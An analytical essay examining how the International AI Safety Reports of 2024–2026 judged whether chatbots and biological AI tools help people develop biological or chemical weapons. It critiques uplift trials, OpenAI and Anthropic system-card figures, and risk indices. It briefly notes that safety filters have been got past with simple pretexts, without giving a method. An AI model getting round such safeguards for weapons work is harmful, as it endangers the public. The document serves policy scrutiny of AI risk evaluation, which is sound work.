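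Ignoring statistical significance would not help much, because even a useless chatbot would come out ahead in about half of all trials. It makes more sense to decide in advance how large a gain would matter, then check whether the trial can rule out a gain of that size. If officials had chosen a gain of one point out of ten, the experts' result could not have ruled it out, and the officials would have had to treat the question as open.

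"Inconclusive" would have been more accurate than "mixed", which suggests that one of the trials had found clear uplift, when both results were null. RAND's estimate was slightly below zero and OpenAI's slightly above, but chance could explain that, and so could the differences between the trials. OpenAI pointed to its unrestricted model, larger sample and shorter tasks. The two teams disagreed mainly in interpretation. Mouton and colleagues thought the models could not help, while OpenAI thought GPT-4 might help experts find information.

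### Information and hands-on skill

Bengio distinguished access to information from the hands-on skill needed to produce an agent, turn it into a weapon and deliver it. He wrote that no existing study had evaluated whether general-purpose AI helps with practical laboratory work. Both trials assessed only written answers, so although the Interim Report refers to help with obtaining pathogens, its evidence concerns help with writing about how to obtain them.

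Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out a plan to be more complex than writing one. OpenAI looked through the participants' searches and found that dangerous instructions were easier to find online than it had expected. Because bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, OpenAI inferred that limited laboratory access and expertise are more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. If that is right, even a much larger trial on paper would have left open the more important question of whether AI helps people with the practical steps.

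The Interim Report's sources on hands-on skill are weak. Bengio wrote that experts theorise that bioengineering, combined with advances in general-purpose AI, may have lowered the practical barriers. His only reference is a book on synthetic biology that the US National Academies published in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The book may support the point about bioengineering, but it cannot be evidence about the chatbots of 2024. He also wrote that current models have some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, citing the interviews by Carter and colleagues that the UK government had already relied on in 2023.

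The interim report said experts disagreed about how far AI could surpass web searches in troubleshooting laboratory work. They agreed that systems able to interpret images and video would be more useful, but nobody had tested this. Language models had already directed laboratory robots in experiments, but mostly in chemistry, and experts doubted that the methods would transfer easily to living organisms. Automated laboratories were also too expensive for most attackers, though commercial laboratories that run experiments remotely might partly remove that obstacle. Biological AI tools still took specialist knowledge to use. No one had a method for predicting when any of these limits might weaken.

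The RAND trial used models available in the summer of 2023, and the OpenAI trial used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools, so these systems were about a year old when the Interim Report came out in May 2024. OpenAI tested a new model, o1, within months of the report, but the first large wet-lab trial came later. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biological weapons. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI wrote that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding on safeguards.

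## What did the January 2025 report change, and do its sources support the new wording?

The Interim Report of May 2024 found no clear current threat from general-purpose AI in biology. Eight months later, in the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio wrote of "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons, "for both novices and experts". He added that new language models can give detailed guidance on making pathogens or toxins that is good enough to "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD".

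Both statements come from the Key Information box at the start of section 2.1.4, on biological and chemical attacks. The box also qualifies them. The practical usefulness of the instructions to novices "remains uncertain", AI's real-world impact on weapons "remains unclear", and anyone building such a weapon would still need substantial expertise and resources. Bengio therefore claimed that AI had made some of the steps easier, not that an attack had become likely. He left open how much this would help someone who had to complete all the steps.

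The new section also covers chemical weapons, which the Interim Report did not assess. Bengio groups them with biological weapons because he considers the materials relatively easy to obtain and the information widely available. He sees a lower risk that AI will spread nuclear and radiological weapons, mainly because the materials are hard to get.

Part of the case concerning experts comes from biological AI tools. Bengio describes AlphaFold 3's gains in predicting how proteins bind to other molecules, and an automated laboratory that took two months to make design improvements that would take people six to twelve months. He also cites a study in which the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed a large proportion of sequences designed with AI, although an update could raise detection to around 97%. These results come mostly from ordinary research, and their relevance to weapons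 is an inference. Bengio acknowledges that treaty commitments and the danger of accidents make it hard to test that inference directly. Some of the evidence was also not new, since his chart of recent advances includes EVEscape, a tool for predicting virus variants whose developers published their results in 2023, before the Interim Report.

Most of the new evidence on chatbots since May 2024 came from one document, the system card that OpenAI (2024) published in September for o1, a series of models that reason at length before they answer. Bengio cites it seven times in the text of the biology section and twice under the chart, with the asterisk that marks an industry source. He also cites Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, which, like the two trials of January 2024, found no significant improvement over the internet.

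### Four figures and their source

OpenAI tested two models for the September card: o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a faster model that is particularly good at programming. It compared them with GPT-4o, which it had released in May. For most of the biology tests, it used versions of the o1 models without safety training to refuse dangerous requests. The table compares Bengio's main figures with OpenAI's measurements.

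| Figure in the 2025 edition | What OpenAI measured | Who judged | Sample | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans better than experts' 72% of the time | Accuracy of o1-preview's answers against experts' answers | Biology experts with doctorates | 44 judges and 5,575 comparisons, across five model versions | None |
| Laboratory instructions preferred 80% of the time, up from 55% | Expected ease of carrying out o1-mini's answers; GPT-4o scored 54% | The same experts | The same comparisons | None |
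| Correct answers on one stage up from 15% to 80% | Written answers by GPT-4o and an o1 model | o1-preview, checked against one specialist | 200 trials; number of questions not given | None for o1; not stated for GPT-4o |
| Accuracy in finding errors in laboratory plans up from 57% to 73% | Multiple-choice answers by GPT-4o and o1-preview | Answer key | 108 questions | Yes for o1-preview; not stated for GPT-4o |

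All four figures have a basis in the card, but the first two describe different models, and Bengio attributes both to "the o1 model". The 72% is o1-preview's score for accuracy, on which o1-mini scored 67%. The 80% is o1-mini's score for ease of execution, on which o1-preview scored 74%. Bengio used the higher score for each measure. On whether its answers were easy to understand, o1-mini scored 51%, about what would be expected by chance. Bengio also names the older model as GPT-4, when it was GPT-4o.

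Bengio's sentence about laboratory instructions is accurate for o1, although he cites the September edition of OpenAI's system card, which has no results for that model. OpenAI released the full o1 model and a new edition of the card on 5 December 2024, the day Bengio's writers stopped work. In the new edition's tests, o1 without safety training won 75% of its comparisons on accuracy and 80% on ease of execution, this time with 46 judges (OpenAI, *o1 System Card*, 2024).

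The December figures may not describe the version of o1 that OpenAI released. The blogger Zvi argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the tests largely did not cover that version. OpenAI (2024) acknowledges in the web edition that it ran its biological tests on a near-final version, but considers the results applicable because the later changes were small improvements, such as better instruction-following.

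### Did the model write better plans than experts?

In the test behind the 72%, judges compared a model's answer to a long question with a human expert's answer. They chose which was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. OpenAI says the questions were about carrying out laboratory tasks. They covered parts of the process, whereas each team in RAND's exercise wrote a whole attack plan. Bengio's word "plans" makes the two tests sound more alike than they were.

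The model was compared with strong expert answers. OpenAI drew them at random from the three highest-scoring answers that experts with internet access had written for the earlier tests of GPT-4o. A model that beats these top answers most of the time would presumably beat a typical expert's answer more often. OpenAI also formatted the answers to reduce differences in style, but it doesn't state whether the judges knew which answer came from a person.

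OpenAI does not give a margin of error for the 72%. If it divided the 5,575 comparisons evenly among the five model versions, each had about 1,100, which would put the margin at roughly three percentage points. The real margin is wider, because each judge made about 127 comparisons and the same few expert answers must have appeared repeatedly. One weak expert answer, or one judge who preferred long answers, could therefore have affected many comparisons.

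A win rate also measures how often one answer beat another, not by how much. A win for one more correct detail counts the same as a win for instructions that would work when the other answer's would fail. Nobody tried either answer in a laboratory, so "easier to execute" was the judges' prediction. They were well qualified to make it, but a beginner might not find the same instructions easy.

OpenAI states that the GPT-4o in these comparisons also lacked safety training, so refusals probably don't explain the older model's lower scores. It came out level with the experts, with a 51.5% win rate on accuracy. All the win rates therefore describe models the public could not use. The released versions refused so consistently at certain stages that OpenAI did not publish overall win rates for them. Bengio mentions neither point. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure a model's capabilities,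 since users may find ways around the safeguards. However, readers of the sentence "LLMs can now provide detailed, step-by-step plans" would reasonably think it described the models available to the public.

The sentence continues "for creating chemical and biological weapons", but the source is too narrow to support this wording because its questions were about biological threats and its judges were biologists. OpenAI added chemical threats to the heading in the December edition, for which specialists from Signature Science worked through 34 scenarios with o1 and rated 22 medium risk and 12 low. According to OpenAI, they found that the model could summarise published literature on new threats but gave no significant uplift in designing feasible new ones. Neither this result nor the tests in the September card support a claim that a chatbot writes better plans for chemical weapons than a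 chemist does.

Bengio also writes that o1 provides details that expert evaluators "could not find online". OpenAI gave six biologists access to o1-preview for a week while they answered the long questions. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet and said it sped up their searches. Two said it gave them information they would not have found online, which is a weaker claim than "could not find", and the test had no control group. The biologists also reported invented citations and trouble with details in very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

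### Does this reverse the null results?

The International AI Safety Report states that earlier models gave no significant improvement over the internet, then continues: "However, the recent o1 model produces plans rated superior". These findings come from different kinds of study, although a reader would take the wording to mean that a new study of the same kind had given the opposite result. The earlier trials compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not, while OpenAI's judges compared a model working alone with a person working alone. The two designs can give different results for the same model, because users may misunderstand or distrust excellent answers, and someone who knows what to ask may still get help from a mediocre model.

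Still, the o1 result is relevant to uplift. If a student in OpenAI's January 2024 trial had copied an o1-preview answer word for word, it would probably have beaten the work of a good expert with a search engine. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a repeat of the trial with an unrestricted o1 would have found a clear difference on written tasks. Bengio could have made this argument explicitly. It would have supported the claim that AI lowers barriers to information, but left its effect on practical work as uncertain as before.

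Bengio also describes the older evidence loosely. He cites RAND's exercise for the claim that laboratory plans generated by language models were no better than those compiled from the internet. In the exercise, people wrote the plans with help from chatbots, and they were planning attacks, of which laboratory work was one part. Bengio puts this result beside the 80% figure for laboratory instructions, which makes the two look directly comparable.

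### From 15% to 80%

The section's largest increase appears under a chart of rising scores. Accuracy on questions about releasing biological weapons, the last of five stages, rose from 15% with GPT-4o to 80% with o1. OpenAI shows these scores only as bars without printed values, so the International AI Safety Report seems to have estimated them from the bars.

OpenAI used o1-preview to grade the answers in this test against a detailed marking guide, and adjusted the guide and the grader after checking the grades with a biosecurity expert. This method is cheap and consistent, and nothing in the card suggests the grades were badly wrong. But o1-preview was grading both its own answers and the ones they were compared with, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the expert agreed with the model's grades.

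OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions either. Its reference to "the four physical success biothreat information questions", followed by the names of four stages, could mean one question per stage. Each score is an average over 200 trials. If those trials were repeated attempts at one or a few questions, a score of 80% would show that the model answers those questions reliably, not that it knows 80% of what there is to know about the stage.

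Refusals may have lowered GPT-4o's score. The chart labels both o1 models as having no safety training but gives no such label for GPT-4o. That is weak evidence, because the label is also missing from the charts of expert comparisons, where OpenAI says GPT-4o had no safety training. The low score is stronger evidence. GPT-4o matched the experts' best answers in one test, yet scored about 15% on one stage of another test that also used long questions about biological threats. If the version in the second test was refusing to answer, part of the 65-point rise reflects greater willingness to answer rather than greater ability. OpenAI may also have changed the questions or the marking, and the card doesn't give enough information to tell which explanation is right.

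Bengio's chart shows four of the five stages that OpenAI tested. It leaves out the first, ideation (choosing what to attempt), which is the only stage on which OpenAI reported poor results for the two new o1 models. The chart also has two lines labelled "Bioweapon creation", one for troubleshooting and one for laboratory tasks. Only three multiple-choice tests in OpenAI's system card could be the source of these lines, and two of the three concern ordinary molecular biology, so at least one of the labels probably overstates its test's connection to bioweapons.

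Bengio warns in the text that the details of the tests are not available, so it is unclear how well they capture the practical difficulties. But he also calls the tests "simulated mass production and delivery tasks", while OpenAI describes written questions, with no simulation of production or delivery.

The rise from 57% to 73% has a firmer basis, and it slightly understates the result, since the final version of o1-preview scored 81%. The test, ProtocolQA, has 108 multiple-choice questions about errors in laboratory protocols, so the rise amounts to 17 more correct answers. Refusals are unlikely to have mattered much, since o1-preview scored almost the same with safety training as without it. The format mattered more. For the December card, OpenAI removed the answer options and had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the questions in their own words. All the models then scored below the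 median scientist, who got 42%. Choosing the right correction from a list is easier than working out what went wrong, which is what a person with a failed experiment has to do.

### What does reference 391 show about novices?

The claim about novices depends on a different source. Bengio writes that tests show language models help novices put together information on biological and chemical threats, "allowing them to develop plans faster than with the internet alone". The source is reference 391, a study by Soice and colleagues in which students at MIT spent an hour questioning chatbots.

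That study describes no control group. It didn't measure how long the same or similar students would have needed with a search engine, so it can't show that the chatbots made them faster. The UK government used the paper more carefully in October 2023, citing it only on acquiring materials and noting separately that studies did not yet control for web search. In January 2025 Bengio used the paper as evidence for a comparison with web search, which the government had found missing.

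Bengio also cites Soice and colleagues for statements about what chatbots will tell a user about acquiring materials, which the study suits better.

The best controlled evidence on speed was against the claim. OpenAI's January 2024 trial timed its participants and found that GPT-4 saved the students no time. Bengio cites that trial two sentences later, among the studies that found no significant improvement. The claim about speed may still be true of newer models, since all six biologists who used o1-preview said that it sped up their searches, but they were experts and were reporting an impression.

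OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was a better source on novices. It reports OpenAI's August 2024 test of whether GPT-4o improved the performance of experts and novices on questions relevant to creating a biological threat. Bengio lists it as reference 3 but does not cite it in the biology section. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored 30–50% (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

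That appears to be a much larger gain than the students had shown with GPT-4 in January. It would have been far better evidence than reference 391 for the statement that AI lowers some barriers for novices. But it would also have raised the question of why OpenAI, after looking at these results, still rated the biological risk of GPT-4o as "low".

### From "low" to "medium"

A month later OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium", and Bengio reports the change as a sign of rising risk. The ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, which has four levels from low to critical. A model reaches medium if it gives experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. One way it can reach high is by giving that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology.

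OpenAI could release a model rated medium as it was, but it had promised not to release one rated high until safeguards lowered the risk. Its decision to release o1-preview therefore depended on how much the model could help people with only basic training, which OpenAI had tested least.

OpenAI nevertheless stated that the models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace. It also considered the medium risk limited because the experts in question already know a great deal, though the capability might be an early sign of what was coming. Bengio leaves out both judgements and writes instead that OpenAI did not assess the models' usefulness for novices. This is correct for o1, but he should also have told readers that OpenAI had drawn a conclusion without that assessment.

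*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* explains why the conclusion was weak. Its author works for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded two of the tests, but wrote in a personal capacity. OpenAI was developing a wet-lab study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview before the study was finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests in the meantime. The author argues that such tests can show that a model is unable to help a novice only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them.

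The model did not clearly fail. On ProtocolQA, the final o1-preview scored 81%, against about 79% for human experts with access to Google. On a test of tacit knowledge it scored about 69%, hardly more than GPT-4o, and OpenAI had published no human scores to compare. On the third test, about copying and joining pieces of DNA, it scored 39%, against 60% for experts. But experts need special software and up to an hour for each of those questions, so a model could fail them and still be a good guide for a beginner. The author also found it suspicious that four of the five model versions had scored exactly 39.4%. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI used only 33 questions. Thirteen correct answers make 39.4%, and ties are common in so short a test.

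The December card included some of the missing comparisons. On the tacit-knowledge test, all the models scored above the median expert's 57% but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. In another test, OpenAI had AI agents carry out practical tasks on a computer, such as looking up a published sequence in a database. One version of o1-preview succeeded in every attempt at the database task and another version in none. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate such work.

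In a comment under the LessWrong post, the developer of BioLP-Bench, another test of finding errors in protocols, noted that two models with similar scores on ProtocolQA could differ by a factor of two on BioLP-Bench. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and 17% on BioLP-Bench, while an older Claude model scored 48% and 7%. If tests of supposedly the same skill give such different results, a score on one of them is poor evidence of whether a model could coach someone through a failed experiment.

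The critic concluded that nobody, possibly including OpenAI, could tell from these tests whether o1-preview had reached the high level. Bengio's "remains uncertain" is closer to that conclusion than OpenAI's statement. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes also tested o1 before its release, as described in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute. Their work appeared too late for Bengio's writers to use, and OpenAI left it out of its system card.

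### The box and the text behind it

The strongest claim in the biology section is in the body text rather than the summary box. Bengio writes in the body that the evidence suggests AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices" to create or access existing biological and chemical weapons. According to the box, AI lowers some barriers, but its practical value for novices is uncertain. Nothing in the section shows a novice creating or obtaining anything. The body is also more definite about what experts could not find online, while the box says "struggle to find".

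The box makes the stronger claim of the two about how models compare with experts. It says that the models' instructions surpass those of people with doctorates, but leaves out the 72% figure. A 72% win rate means that experts did at least as well in more than a quarter of the comparisons. The box also doesn't mention that the developer ran the tests, or that most of the evidence on language models comes from one company.

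The most important reservations are spread through the report's main text. Nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a model's instructions, and Bengio writes that this makes the credibility of the risks "an area of substantial debate". He notes that a novice with a good plan may be unable to carry it out, and that the models often omit crucial safety information. Because studies define novices differently, and some don't define them at all, it is hard to say how many people a result applies to.

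Secrecy is the only reservation the box discusses at length. Evidence about malicious actors and their constraints is confidential, as are some safety assessments. Bengio concludes that policymakers must act on incomplete information and take account of classified research. His writers were reviewing scientific literature, so "growing evidence" can refer only to public evidence. The confidential evidence might make the risk look larger or smaller, and readers of the report can't know which.

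A policymaker who read only the box would get a fair idea of the uncertainty but an exaggerated idea of how well the models had done against experts. The strongest sentence in the body, quoted alone, is a stronger claim than any of the studies tested.

### The note on o3 and the February update

Bengio added a late note about o3, an OpenAI model announced after the writers had finished. The note applies to the whole edition, but the Key Information box on biology has a mark referring readers to it, and the boxes on reliability and bias don't. Bengio attributes o3's gains partly to giving a model more computing power for each problem. He reports no biological test, and connects o3 to weapons only by observing that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks.

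That was a reasonable inference from one recent case, since general scientific reasoning and scores on biological tests had risen together from GPT-4o to o1. But the improvement was in written answers, and further gains of that kind would not have shown whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Bengio also wrote that o3 could help protect against misuse. The note was a reason to read the biology section as a possible underestimate of what models could do by the time of publication, but not a reason to revise the section's judgement about novices.

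The update log on the government's web page for the report by Bengio and colleagues lists no correction to the sentence about novices and reference 391. Its only two entries are for the report's first publication on 29 January 2025 and the addition of translations of the executive summary on 18 February. The government later withdrew the page because the report had moved to its own website.

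## What does the 2026 report say, and what stands behind "could not exclude"?

The January 2025 edition based its judgement of chatbots and biology mostly on one company's tests of one model. Bengio and colleagues revised that judgement in the First Key Update, published between editions in October 2025. They wrote that preliminary tests indicate AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but that the evidence base "remains limited and contested".

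The Key Update's "could soon" is more cautious than the main text of the January report, which described AI as already "helping novices". But the update's Key Information box states that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats" and doesn't mention that the evidence is disputed. Someone who reads only the box will think researchers have demonstrated uplift, while the text that follows describes it as something that could happen soon.

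Much of the new evidence came from AI companies. The Key Update cites five documents for the claim that models can explain how to obtain pathogens, simplify procedures and find laboratory errors, and all five are by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The main addition not marked as industry work is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which language models did better than 94% of the specialists who took it. The Key Update also covers AI "co-scientists", which propose hypotheses and design experiments, and cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers and can shorten some from months to hours. Bengio and colleagues infer that skills whose scarcity used to hold back weapons development may spread more widely, though people remain essential to the work.

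They also warn that many of the studies lack peer review or independent replication. They cite a sceptical review in the continuing debate about whether current systems would help realistic attackers. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) examined research on two possible routes to harm: language models as a source of information and plans, and biological AI tools as a means of making new biological agents. They found the studies early-stage, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency, and concluded that the literature did not suggest an immediate risk from the systems of the time. Their review dates from December 2024, before companies released the 2025 models with extra safeguards.

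Bengio wrote in the foreword to the Second Key Update, in November 2025, that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. The International AI Safety Report has had two key updates since January 2025, the first and this one, according to the Australian government's web edition of the *First key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026.

### What three companies decided in 2025

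The central statement on biology in the February 2026 edition is about what companies did. Bengio and colleagues write that "several major AI developers" gave their new systems extra protections in 2025 because they "could not rule out the possibility" of a novice using the systems to develop weapons. The executive summary uses the words "could not exclude" instead. The sentence in the biology section cites five documents, all published by the three companies it refers to: OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

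Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of measures in its Responsible Scaling Policy to prevent theft of the model and limit its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests had not definitively shown that the model was capable enough to require ASL-3, but the company could not rule out that further testing would.

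OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web, and then with the reasoning version of GPT-5. It treated both as "High" under its Preparedness Framework, a level for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and for the first time activated the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach" and said it lacked "definitive evidence". According to the First Key Update, OpenAI could not rule out that the models would help novices create biological weapons. In September 2024, the company had stated that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to do so.

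Google DeepMind added safeguards for a different kind of reason. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was its first model to trigger an early warning for chemical and biological risk under the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The First Key Update explains that the company judged the model's technical knowledge sufficient to count as an early warning sign. This is a positive finding about the model's knowledge, but a limited one, because the early warning level is presumably below the level the company considers critical.

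"Could not exclude" therefore fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google. The word "novices" fits OpenAI best, because Bengio and colleagues mention novices only when giving OpenAI's reason. Anthropic's reason refers to a capability threshold and Google's to technical knowledge. The companies may define their thresholds by what a novice could do, but the 2026 edition doesn't explain this, so readers can't check its main sentence against its description of the three decisions.

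The safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that these filters have improved but remain imperfect, and that researchers have got past them with simple pretexts.

### Five versions of one sentence

The statement about the companies appears at least five times in the 2026 edition, and no two versions are the same.

| Place in the 2026 edition | Who or what could not rule it out | Kind of help | Weapons |
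|---|---|---|---|
| List of key developments | Testing before release | "Meaningfully help novices" | Biological |
| Executive summary | Developers | "Assist novices" | Biological and chemical |
| Introduction | Developers, who could not do so "confidently" | "Assist novices" | Not specified |
| Key Information box on biology | Developers | "Meaningfully assist novices" | Biological |
| Main text on biology | Developers | "Assist novices" | Not specified, in a passage on both kinds |

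The word "meaningfully" makes the largest difference. Without it, the sentence covers almost any help to a novice, even a correct explanation of one textbook term, and nobody could have excluded that for any chatbot since 2023. With it, the help has to be large enough to matter, though Bengio and colleagues don't say how large that is. The executive summary, which more people will read than any other part, omits the word.

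The word "confidently", which appears only in the introduction, also weakens the claim. A company that thought its model was probably harmless could truthfully say that it could not confidently rule out the danger. The versions also differ on chemical weapons: the executive summary includes them, while the First Key Update describes OpenAI's doubt as being about biological weapons alone. These differences seem to come from separate editing rather than separate judgements, since all five versions describe the same few releases. But a journalist or official who quotes one version will not know that another differs slightly.

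Read literally, each version reports a precaution and the uncertainty behind it, and would still be true if the models turned out to give novices no useful help. The biology section makes this fairly clear, since its box on the three companies refers to "precautionary safety measures" and quotes OpenAI on the lack of definitive evidence.

The executive summary gives a different impression. Its paragraph on biological and chemical risks is under the heading "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing" and does not mention any uplift study. The first of its three sentences says that AI systems can provide information relevant to such weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. The second is the sentence about the companies, without the word "precautionary", and the third concerns material barriers. The companies' decisions are evidence that three companies thought the danger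 possible enough to act on, but in that position they look like evidence of the danger itself.

### Better than 94% of virologists

The 2026 edition's most prominent result on models' abilities comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting, Seth Donoughe and other researchers published in April 2025. Its questions, some with images, measure how well someone can troubleshoot virology laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the specialists tested. The First Key Update adds that the questions require knowledge that virologists themselves consider rare.

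The 94% figure is the share of specialists who did worse than o3, not the share of questions o3 got right. If the average specialist answered two questions in ten correctly, a model that answered four could beat nearly all of them and still be wrong more often than right. Such a model could be very useful to a virologist, who can recognise a bad suggestion, but a beginner who followed every suggestion might waste months.

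The wording also became slightly broader between October and February. The First Key Update compared the models with 94% of "tested subject experts", but the 2026 edition refers to "domain experts", which reads as if the sample represented the whole profession.

Bengio and colleagues use the result as an example of AI providing "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'". This is reasonable if it means only some kinds. Laboratory workers learn from experience why a culture has failed, and a model that can answer such questions has learned part of this from text. But in a test, someone competent has already noticed and described the problem, whereas a novice in the laboratory would have to notice it and know which details to report. The test also did not measure how well a person performs with the model's help.

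The 2026 edition then says that "these capabilities" have led some experts to argue that AI makes developing such weapons "somewhat easier" than internet access alone. Its only source for this is a 2024 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The o3 result came out a year after that report, so the 2026 edition presents an older opinion as a reaction to newer evidence. The argument may well be right, and stronger now than in 2024.

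There is little doubt now that models score above specialists on such tests. Bengio and colleagues used figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to plot the best scores on several biological and chemical tests as a percentage of expert performance. The leading models approach or exceed 100% on a range of these tests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tracks more than a dozen measures across nine companies' models. It also finds that frontier models have passed the human-expert baselines and that their scores are still rising.

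### One positive uplift study

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed", as the Interim Report did in 2024. The Interim Report used the word to describe two null results. The word is better justified in 2026 because there is now a positive result as well. People with AI systems that lacked the relevant safeguards received "substantial assistance" on stand-ins for the task of acquiring a biological weapon, compared with people who had only the internet.

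This result comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Bengio and colleagues do not give the number of participants, their level of training or the size of the effect. They call the trial a "real-world uplift study", but their definition does not require laboratory work, so a trial in which people only write plans would qualify. The term "real-world" could easily mislead, since many readers will picture a laboratory.

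Anthropic's system card has replaced OpenAI's o1 card, which the January 2025 edition cited nine times. The new biology section cites Anthropic's card eight times, counting one box and one chart caption. The January 2025 edition based its claim that language models make novices faster on an uncontrolled classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues. The new edition instead cites Anthropic for a similar claim, that novices can find relevant information and put it in context faster with a language model than with internet searches alone. Anthropic's study is a much better basis for the claim because it had an internet-only group, even though Anthropic sells the model it tested.

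In the same card, Anthropic also says it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The two statements can both be true, because a model may help people substantially with a test task and still fall short of the level at which the company would expect serious harm, or the test task may be too unlike the real one for the company to tell. But the section reports the substantial help and the lack of definitive evidence in different places and doesn't explain how they fit together.

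Bengio and colleagues discount the two January 2024 trials, by RAND and OpenAI. They describe the effects as absent or small and generally not statistically significant, and add that the samples were small, the participants perhaps unrepresentative and the models soon out of date. These points are fair. They are also careful about the new result, writing that larger studies are needed to confirm that AI helps substantially more than the internet. That sentence refers to "controlled studies" in the plural, although the section describes only one that found such an effect. Another study of novices, partly funded by the companies' Frontier Model Forum, had not reported its results when the edition went to press.

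The 2026 edition also explains at more length than its predecessor why such studies are rare. Researchers who test how much AI helps with weapons development may unintentionally break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing their results might help an attacker. So they use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Evaluators also tend to test one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk, and add that the tests have covered chemical risks less than biological ones.

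### Counting biological AI tools

The 2026 edition reports that 23% of the highest-performing specialised tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. Both figures come from the Global Risk Index, a joint project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. The edition also reports that only 3% of 375 specialised tools had any safeguards, a figure from a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI. The two sources cover different lists of tools, so readers cannot combine their percentages.

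The 23% figure is based on small numbers. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* covered 57 state-of-the-art tools and gave 13 of them (23%) its highest rating, "Red". If 61.5% of those 13 were fully open source, that is eight tools, or 14% of the 57. One tool more or fewer would change the 61.5% by almost eight points. The index rated another 15 tools "Amber", meaning each needs a separate follow-up, and 29 received neither rating.

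A Red rating is a judgement about what someone could do with a tool, not evidence that anyone has misused it or that its designs work. Some of the Red tools predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, and vaccine developers want the same predictions. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026), who co-wrote the index, says the tools could speed up work on drugs and vaccines but might also help people develop new pathogens.

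The index also seems to count access as part of the risk, since Bengio and colleagues attribute the high ratings to "dangerous capabilities and accessibility". If so, open-source tools were more likely to be among the 13, and their high share of that group is partly a product of the method. However the index reached its ratings, it still matters that eight leading tools with worrying abilities were free for anyone to download. One reason, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, is that the output of such tools may involve no transfer of regulated material, and so may trigger no licence requirement or duty to report.

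The third percentage comes from Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. They wrote in 2025 that "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 biological models, which would be about ten, had any of the safeguards they looked for, such as filtering dangerous data out of the training set, assessing risks, refusing certain requests and controlling access. Bengio and colleagues leave out the second half of the sentence, which says that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards. This omission matters because many biological models may have no dangerous use and so need no safeguards. The share of dangerous tools without safeguards would be a more useful figure, but neither source gives it.

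The survey is also older than its place in a 2026 report suggests. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a larger database of 1,196 models, built partly to capture releases since September 2024, so the 3% figure probably describes mostly earlier models. RAND similarly calls existing assessments of these tools mostly static, and is developing a version of the index that it can update continuously.

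Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the index, was in the writing group for the 2026 edition. So were Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and in this case it included people from both sides of the argument.

### A new virus that infects bacteria

Researchers used a biological foundation model to generate the whole genome of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Biological foundation models are large models trained on biological data that scientists can adapt to many tasks. Bengio and colleagues call the result the first example of generative AI design at the scale of a genome, with the "important caveat" that the virus does not infect humans.

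Their source is a September 2025 preprint and a news report in *Nature*. The experiment shows that a model can produce a complete, working viral genome. This partly answers a doubt raised in 2023, when Carter and colleagues considered it very uncertain whether AI tools would ever reliably design anything as complex as a pathogen. The experiment does not show how often such designs fail, or whether the method would work for viruses that infect people. Trained scientists with a laboratory did the work, so it is evidence about what experts can do, not novices.

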